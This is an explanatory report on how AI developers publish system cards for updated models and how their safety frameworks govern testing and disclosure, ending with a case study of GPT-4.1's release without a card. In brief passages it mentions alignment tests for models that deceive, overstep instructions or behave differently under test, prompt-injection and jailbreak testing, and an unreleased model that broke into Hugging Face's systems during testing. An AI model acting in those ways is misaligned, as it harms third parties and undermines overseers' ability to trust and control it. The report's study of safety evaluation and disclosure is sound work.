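# When AI developers publish system cards for updated models

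## What is a system card, and what counts as an update to a model?

A system card is a report in which the developer of an AI model explains how it tested the model for safety, what risks it found and what safeguards it put in place. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major releases, and Google calls its comparable document a "model card". Customers, researchers and regulators read these documents because they have few other ways to learn how a developer tested a model before selling it.

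A card describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list of its cards, includes sixteen entries dated 2026 for the Gemini family alone. A developer may release a changed model under a new name with a launch event, or change a model without renaming it. In both cases, the developer has to decide whether the existing card is still accurate and, if it isn't, what to publish.

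### From two pages to three hundred

Model cards came before system cards. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind small models with a single job, such as their worked examples, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. Their main worry was uneven performance, such as face-recognition software that works for most people but fails for darker-skinned women. The template's nine sections include the model's basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

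The original proposal covered updates. Its template has a field for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can match known bugs to the right version. The toxicity example compares two versions of the same classifier. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian"; version 5, after work to reduce the bias, gave much more even results. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. This rule is very strict, but it was easy to follow when the card was two pages long and the model did one thing.

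The model card format did not suit general-purpose chatbots well. As *EvalCards* (2025) points out, the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments, which are central to judging such a model. It also covers only the model, while people use a product built around one. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. Meta's early cards explained in plain language how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for far more technical documents.

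Anthropic's list of its documents shows the change of name, with a "model card" for Claude 3 and a "system card" for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Google kept the term "model card". The label is a poor guide to the contents, since Google's recent model cards also report on safety tests, and Claude's system cards are mostly about the model.

### What a current card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a good example, at 319 pages according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two products share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

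The card opens with tests for dangerous capabilities, which follow the company's safety framework, its written policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the capability threshold for novel ones, though it said this second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Hacking ability has its own chapter. The next tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. A chapter on agents, meaning models that act on a computer by themselves, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The alignment assessment, almost 120 pages long, covers whether the model deceives people, oversteps its instructions or behaves differently when it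 recognises a test. The rest is mainly a chapter on the model's possible welfare and many ordinary performance benchmarks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics. It shows how demanding tests for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, have become. OpenAI used both a fixed set of attacks and automated attackers that adjust their approach over a long conversation. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*.

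Both cards also report work by outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, safeguards and alignment, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, looked at how far the model could automate AI research. The security firm Gray Swan worked on prompt injection for OpenAI. These results are published in a document that the developer wrote, which limits their independence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula saw similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

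Model documentation has no common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models (models near the limit of current capability) and 100 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone.

### Kinds of update

This report defines a model update broadly, as any change to a released model or to how its developer serves it. At least six kinds occur in practice.

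**A new numbered version.** Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable 5.2 an upgrade. The developer picks the number, and no convention defines how much retraining a step of 0.1 represents.

**A new snapshot under an old name.** A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the previous ones, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use on the same day. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) labels them "July" and "August". A user who knows only the name GPT-5.6 Sol can't tell which set of test results applies.

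One kind of update is **a smaller or specialised model derived from a larger one**. For example, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google adapted to operate a web browser, and Google published a separate card for it. A model that can click buttons and fill in forms can do damage that a model limited to conversation can't, so tests of the parent model don't cover all of its risks.

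GPT-5.5 Pro is a new setting of GPT-5.5, with the same weights but more computing in parallel for each answer. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the results for the ordinary model as strong proxies for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. Proxy evaluation means using results from one model or setting as evidence about another. Whether the proxy is good depends on the question. Extra computing seems unlikely to make a model ruder, but it can make it better at hard technical problems, which the dangerous-capability tests measure. OpenAI's method for the August models reflects this difference. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest.

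**A preview that becomes generally available.** OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when access was limited to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed thirteen days later. The model may barely change between preview and general release, but many more people, and more kinds of people, start using it. A model can also be open to the public while still labelled experimental, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was before Google had published any card for it.

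**A developer can change a model's safeguards or instructions without changing its weights.** Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against people using it to build rival AI models. The safeguard silently made the model's answers worse, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that corrupts its own replies without telling the user, and many researchers were angrier. In response, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to a different Claude model, and updated the system card's description two days after the card was published. This changed the product for the affected users, although Fable 5's weights stayed the same.

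The system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation, also belongs in this last group. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the system prompt on claude.ai. A company that builds its own app on the model writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't automatically get the revised one.

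### What a developer can publish

The most thorough response is a full new card. Anthropic published one for Fable 5.1 and another for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model that the company said did not advance its capability frontier. The Sonnet 5 *System Card* (2026) rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, which readers could not have learned from the older cards. Even a full card may rely on earlier documents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses that card's alignment risk section under the heading of a "delta", a statement of what has changed since the last assessment.

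An addendum is shorter and extends an existing card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 repeats a selection of the main tests, including refusals, prompt injection and an automated alignment audit. An addendum can also come out after the change it describes. OpenAI altered ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress, but didn't publish the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses, but for more than three weeks users couldn't check this against a card that described the model they were using. OpenAI still issues addenda, and its *Deployment safety* page lists them next to full cards.

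A developer can instead edit the old card and date the edit. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card gained six entries in its first month. One records a correction to health scores that came from a misconfigured test, another a new appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a third an appendix on a new line of always-on agents. Anthropic's log for Fable 5 also lists spelling changes alongside the replacement of a safeguard. A log like this is much better than a silent edit, but a reader has to work out from each line whether the developer fixed a mistake in the text or changed the product. Google's list is even less informative because it gives only a single "published or updated" date for each card.

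The next level down is a line of results on a web page, which gives scores but doesn't discuss the risks. The lowest level is publishing nothing. The best-known dispute at these levels is over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which drew less attention, appears on Google's list only in a footnote explaining that it was an experimental release.

Similar updates don't always get the same kind of document. Anthropic published an addendum for Opus 4.1 but a full card for Fable 5.1, though both were steps of 0.1. GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5's Deep Think mode both spend extra computing on each answer, but OpenAI mostly used GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for Pro's, while Google wrote a separate card for Deep Think.

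### Why an old card can stop being true

Retraining can shift behaviour that the developer wasn't trying to change. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. But it did worse on self-harm, by a statistically significant margin, in simulated conversations with difficult users. OpenAI did not see this decline in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy, so the worse result may matter little in practice. Still, nobody could have predicted it from the older model's card, so finding it required a new test.

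When only the safeguards change, some of the old test results remain valid. OpenAI runs its content and jailbreak tests on the model without the filters used in the product. Adding a new filter doesn't invalidate those scores, though it makes them a less accurate guide to what users will encounter. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards and others on Fable 5 with them. If those safeguards change, the Fable 5 results may no longer hold.

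Conclusions about capability thresholds are also fragile because they are yes-or-no judgments based on evidence that varies by degree. If it was already hard to judge whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, a modest improvement in biology could change the answer, even in an update the developer considers minor.

Mamirov and colleagues write that large changes to models rarely lead to matching changes in their documents. This is an observation, not a count of cases; their study measured how complete the documents were at one point in time. Counting cases would be difficult, partly because the tests change too. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since its policies, graders and test sets have changed, and that the figures it now gives for an older model may come from a later version than the one it launched. Comparing scores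 from different cards therefore doesn't show whether a model got worse. Someone has to run both versions through the same test, and only the developer can do that for an older snapshot that the public can no longer use.

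## Which updates do developers say need new safety documents?

Most large AI developers' safety frameworks mention updated models, but mainly to set out when to test them. The rules on publishing the results are shorter and vaguer, so a developer may have to run a full set of tests on an update without having to publish anything. The gap is clearest at OpenAI, which has one rule for testing, two slightly different promises about publishing and, since May 2026, a separate framework for its legal duties.

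### When OpenAI has to test

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

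Section 3.2 of the framework sets out which releases OpenAI must test. The general rule covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks "are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how a model could cause severe harm and how well the protections against this work. OpenAI then gives four examples of deployments that the rule covers:

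- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system, including important ones used only inside the company, that substantially advances the capability frontier
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means that the existing reports don't fit any more
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one), if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

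The example about deployment conditions is useful because a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. The example about incremental updates is much harder to apply. The word "unexpectedly" presumably refers to OpenAI's expectations, so a large improvement that the company expected doesn't literally fit. The updated model might still count as a new frontier model, but the main text of the framework doesn't define that term either.

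Section 3.2 is also circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it has measured the update's capabilities. It would be sensible for OpenAI to run some quick benchmarks on every update and start the full procedure if the results were surprising, but section 3.2 doesn't require those benchmarks.

A footnote narrows the rule further. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it previously judged below High, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Quantizing means storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.) The exemption doesn't cover models derived from one already judged High. It is unclear whether "safety measures" includes tests or only safeguards.

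Suppose OpenAI has written a Safeguards Report for a model that is already High in cybersecurity, and the next version is better at hacking but still far below Critical. If the existing report still addresses the risks, the general rule doesn't cover the new version. This is defensible, since the protections are already in place and testing takes time. But over a series of updates, a model could become much better at hacking while staying below Critical, without any single update triggering the rule.

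When it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. The framework gives outsiders no such right, so they wouldn't normally find out that the group had decided an update wasn't covered.

For a model that is in scope, OpenAI runs automated tests before release, using the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group then makes recommendations to OpenAI's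 leadership, which makes the final decision.

### When OpenAI has to publish

In section 5.2, OpenAI says it will release information about its Preparedness results "for major deployments". The main text never defines that term, and section 3.2 doesn't use it. An update could therefore be risky enough to need testing but not major enough for OpenAI to publish the results.

When OpenAI considers a deployment major, it promises to describe the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked area, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. If the model is beyond High, it will also describe the safeguards. It can redact or summarise all of this, for example to protect intellectual property. Section 5.2 sets no deadline and doesn't require a system card, so a blog post a month after the release could satisfy it.

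OpenAI worded the promise differently in its announcement the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". This is firmer about timing, because "with" implies that the findings come out alongside the model. The announcement also lists six earlier releases as precedents: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. o3-mini was a small, cheap model, while Operator and deep research were products built on models. If all of these count as frontier model releases, the category is broad. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 one day earlier without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, so whether the promise applies to a given update depends on how OpenAI chooses to classify it.

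Both promises also cover only results under the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out much of what people look for in a system card. For example, neither promise required OpenAI to publish the August 2026 decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results, because those results don't concern weapons, hacking or automated AI research. OpenAI published them anyway, as it does many other results that the framework doesn't mention, but it could stop doing so without breaking its written rules.

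An early review on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the broad scope for testing but read the transparency section as a plan to keep sharing what OpenAI already shared, which it considered inadequate. The 2023 version of the framework had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations, a commitment that OpenAI ignored, according to the review. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it, which the review called weaker but more honest. The review is openly hostile to OpenAI and says that the company habitually drops inconvenient promises. Whether or not that is true, section 5.2 commits OpenAI to very little for an ordinary update.

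### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

These rules may soon change, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI made the decision because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and because there was preliminary evidence, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

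Version 2 is the latest that OpenAI is known to have published. OpenAI was still using that version's definition of Critical in September, when it explained how it was preparing to release Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices.

In that document, OpenAI says it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. At present, the duty to test depends on what OpenAI is about to deploy. A rule based on training would apply before anyone had decided whether to call the result a new model or an update, which would remove a lot of the ambiguity in section 3.2. The rule alone wouldn't give the public more to read,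 because developers can keep safety documentation internal.

### OpenAI's framework for its legal duties

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts of it to specific legal requirements.

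The new framework is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. It also includes much less severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. However, it applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power the developer used in training.

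OpenAI writes a Model Report on its risk assessment and safeguards for each model in scope. It also promises to publish details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", which is clearer than "major deployments", at least for new models. Under section 4, OpenAI will update the Model Report for a model that has already launched if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". This rule applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

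OpenAI gives three examples of how this could happen. Further post-training, in which a developer refines a model after its main training run, might materially change what the model can do. A new use or integration might materially increase the risk, or there might be a serious incident. The framework also requires OpenAI to document its reasons for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. This is a good idea because it makes the company think about what would invalidate its assessment before it has an update to ship. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those conditions.

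Even if nothing seems to have gone wrong, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable frontier models. It will not consider an update necessary if any one of the following is true:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code

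Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released the August versions of GPT-5.6 four weeks after the general release in July. A model may well no longer be among OpenAI's most capable when its first review is due, and if it still is, there is a good chance that a successor will be less than a month away. The exception for planned releases makes sense if the successor arrives on time and everyone moves to it, but less sense if the older model stays on sale, as older models often do.

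Section 4 also provides for "light touch" evaluations, which are quicker than a full risk assessment. OpenAI uses them to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or a new Model Report. It "may from time to time" run them, for example on "the release of an updated model", but is not required to. This is the only place in either framework where an update is a reason to test regardless of how much better the model is.

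The framework requires OpenAI to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to the framework itself, but sets no comparable deadline for updating a Model Report.

### Anthropic's numerical test

Anthropic has tried to define a significant update with a number. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute combines the computing used in a training run with the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gets the same results from half the computing doubles effective compute.

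Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, added a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still ask for it. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six partly to avoid rushed work, and it admitted that it had once finished its evaluations three days late under the old rule.

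This rule is better than "unexpectedly significant" because the company commits to it before it knows the results. The six-month limit is especially useful because it stops a developer from making many small updates without ever testing their combined effect. However, outsiders can't check the fourfold figure, because Anthropic doesn't publish the effective compute of its models and converting benchmark scores into effective compute takes judgment.

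In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its internal capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model. An update that wasn't "notably more capable" didn't need a new capability report, so there might be nothing new to summarise.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, shifted the emphasis from individual models to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. The fourfold test no longer applies, so Anthropic again decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. But unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rule directly requires the company to publish when capability increases by that much.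 According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic cited the safeguards in one of these reports, which was 186 pages long, when it argued in August 2026 that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also replaced numerical triggers with qualitative ones. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This rule addresses updates more directly than OpenAI's and covers improvements that the company expected, but it is still about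 assessment. Under the framework, Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but the framework doesn't specify which updates need a public model card.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, applies to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a modest update to a leading model would probably be covered, while a large update to a weaker model might not be. Meta said it planned to continue sharing information through model cards and research papers, but didn't commit to doing so for each release.

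xAI's Risk Management Framework, in the version from August 2025, sets pass marks. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons, and its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK should be below one half. You can argue that these marks are too lenient, especially the second. But they don't depend on how the model compares with its predecessor, so on a literal reading every updated system has to meet them again. xAI's rule on publication is weaker. An earlier draft mentioned sharing benchmark results with "relevant audiences" upon new major releases, which has the same problem as OpenAI's "major deployments" and doesn't clearly include the public.

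### What the companies promised governments

The developers have also made promises about reporting outside their own frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. This describes what a system card should contain more completely than section 5.2 of OpenAI's framework does.

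It is unclear which updates are "within scope". The commitments apply only to models that are more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier" (examples include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2). If that means the frontier of July 2023, almost every major model of 2026 is in scope, including the small ones. If the frontier moves, a release is in scope only when it beats every other model available at the time, which most updates don't. The text allows the first reading, though it seems too broad to be what the companies intended.

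The G7's code of conduct, from October 2023, comes closer to a rule for updates. Under the code, developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and keep these reports up to date. The second request applies to existing reports, however small the change to the model. This is the nearest any of these texts gets to the old principle that a model card should change whenever the model does. But the code is voluntary and sets no deadline for revisions.

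Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The commitments list public reporting of capabilities and limitations as a best practice but don't require a report for each release. A company could arguably meet the transparency promise with an occasional progress report. OpenAI (2025) published one before the February 2025 Paris summit, saying it remained committed to the promises from Seoul and the earlier Bletchley summit.

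### One update under each rule

The table shows what each set of rules would require for an update that writes better code than the model it replaces. In this example, the developer expected the improvement, the new model handles the same types of input and output as before, and it doesn't cross any capability threshold. The developer would have to do some testing to know whether it had crossed a threshold.

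| Rules | Does the developer have to test? | Does it have to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Only if it's a frontier model or could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Only if it's a "major deployment" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if it counts as a new model in scope; otherwise light-touch tests are optional | Yes, if it counts as a model launch; otherwise there is no clear public duty |
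| Anthropic, version 2 | A preliminary check; full tests after a fourfold gain or six months | A summary, if there is a new capability report |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Enough to judge whether it's significantly more capable | Only if it is significantly more capable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Yes, if the performance gain is material | No specific duty |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes, if the model is at the frontier | No specific duty |
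| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, against the fixed pass marks | No clear public duty |
| White House, 2023 | Yes, if within scope | Yes, if significant and within scope |
| G7 code, 2023 | Yes | A new report if significant; otherwise keep the old one up to date |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, if the model is at the frontier | No report for each release |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whether an update needs testing depends heavily on the previous model's capabilities, even if the coding scores are identical. If the previous model was far below High in cybersecurity, a modest gain in coding wouldn't plausibly bring the update to High. If it was just below High, the same gain could be enough, because finding and exploiting software flaws is partly a coding skill, so OpenAI would have to test. If it was already High and had a suitable Safeguards Report, OpenAI would need to consider whether the update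 might reach Critical.

The name OpenAI gives an update can also affect which standard applies. If OpenAI calls the update a new model, the promise in the Frontier Governance Framework to publish details at launch seems to apply. If it releases the same weights under the old name, it can treat the change as an update to an existing model, and the higher "materially undermined" standard applies instead. Neither framework has a rule for deciding when an update becomes a new model.

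OpenAI released the August versions of GPT-5.6 under their old names and published a system card for them the same day, without first having to settle publicly whether the change was a "major deployment".

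## Why did OpenAI publish no system card for GPT-4.1?

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that the model had no system card because it was "not a frontier model". A month later, the company added that it had already documented stronger models. These are good reasons to think that GPT-4.1 didn't create a new risk of catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence that it was as safe as the models it replaced. OpenAI's own scores later suggested that GPT-4.1 was easier to jailbreak.

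### A release for developers

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, includes a long appendix of benchmark results and praise from customers such as Thomson Reuters, but no safety results. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card.

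OpenAI clearly expected people to use the model widely. It wrote that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and recommended them for building agents. It also announced that it would turn off GPT-4.5 Preview, which had a system card, in the API on 14 July, which meant asking developers to move to GPT-4.1. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities and much cheaper.

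OpenAI's argument is also hard to reconcile with its handling of GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) published a full card for that model on 27 February, even though it said in the card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It said the model had no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests for dangerous capabilities. This was close to what the company later said about GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.5 card still covered refusals, jailbreaks, bias, hacking and biological weapons, and it included work by two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and METR.

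Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line within hours, for unclear reasons. The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI listed GPT-4.5 among its examples of publishing results "with each frontier model release". It is hard to find a consistent definition of "frontier" in these statements. One could reasonably argue that GPT-4.5 deserved a card because it was OpenAI's largest model, while GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model for programmers, but that is a different distinction from whether a model is at the frontier.

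### How capable was GPT-4.1?

The launch post compares GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's earlier models. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (coding exercises) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
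| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens (finding the right passage in a long text) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

The gain of 21.4 points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified is large, and it put GPT-4.1 ahead of both reasoning models. OpenAI left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they wouldn't run on its systems. If you count those as failures, GPT-4.1's score falls to 52.1. (The post also claims a gain of 26.6 points over GPT-4.5, but the figures in its own table give 16.6.)

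Most of the other evidence supports OpenAI. Both reasoning models were far better than GPT-4.1 at mathematics, clearly better at science, and also better on the Aider exercises. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* noted that the model trailed Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks, although coding was supposed to be its strength. A month later, The Decoder's *OpenAI brings its new GPT-4.1 model to ChatGPT users* described it as less chatty than GPT-4o but otherwise on par with the latest version of that model. The two were similar partly because OpenAI had been adding many of the same improvements to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

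GPT-4.1 was therefore not OpenAI's strongest model overall, but it was the strongest of these five at fixing software and finding passages in long documents. Skill at fixing software is relevant to hacking. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI published results on more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system. With twelve attempts at each, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the university ones and 2% of the professional ones. OpenAI published no such figures with GPT-4.1, although it was much better at programming. Since GPT-4.5 scored so low, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have come close to a dangerous level. Readers had to infer this, though OpenAI could have addressed it in a two-page addendum.

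### OpenAI's defence

For its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy. A spokesperson pointed to two texts, one of which was the Preparedness Framework's rule on which deployments OpenAI has to test. That rule does not cover publication, and OpenAI released that version of the framework a day after it released GPT-4.1.

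The other text was a 2023 post in which OpenAI had limited its commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the same ambiguous limit as in the White House commitments. GPT-4.1 was well past the frontier of 2023, so the spokesperson's answer holds only if the frontier is updated as new models are released.

OpenAI expanded on its reasons on 14 May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that the new models introduced no new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output such as audio, and did not surpass o3, a stronger model that already had a card. VentureBeat reported that paying subscribers got GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, one of the model's research leads,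 said that OpenAI had meant to keep GPT-4.1 in the API but that users wanted it in ChatGPT.

The argument has some merit. If a more capable model is already public and its developer has shown that it doesn't cross any dangerous threshold, a less capable one should give an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere. If the new model also handles the same kinds of input as its predecessor, it is less likely to allow a new type of attack. Safety researchers have limited time, and weeks of work on a card for a mid-range model could mean less testing of the next dangerous one.

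Using tests of stronger models to justify skipping a system card for GPT-4.1 has some problems. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so on launch day GPT-4.1 could only be compared with older models such as o1 and o3-mini, and it beat both on SWE-bench Verified. More importantly, an attacker needs a model that is capable and also complies with harmful requests. Tests of a stronger model give a rough upper limit on what a weaker one can do, but they don't measure how easily someone can jailbreak the weaker one. A slightly less capable model that is much easier to jailbreak could be more useful to a criminal.

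The move to ChatGPT also weakened the defence. A developer using the API can test a model before building on it and add filters around it, neither of which is realistic for someone on ChatGPT's free tier.

### The critics

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was concerned about whether the company was being honest about its own rules. He thought people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and that it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wrote on X that he'd "like OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". OpenAI could have met this modest request without running more tests.

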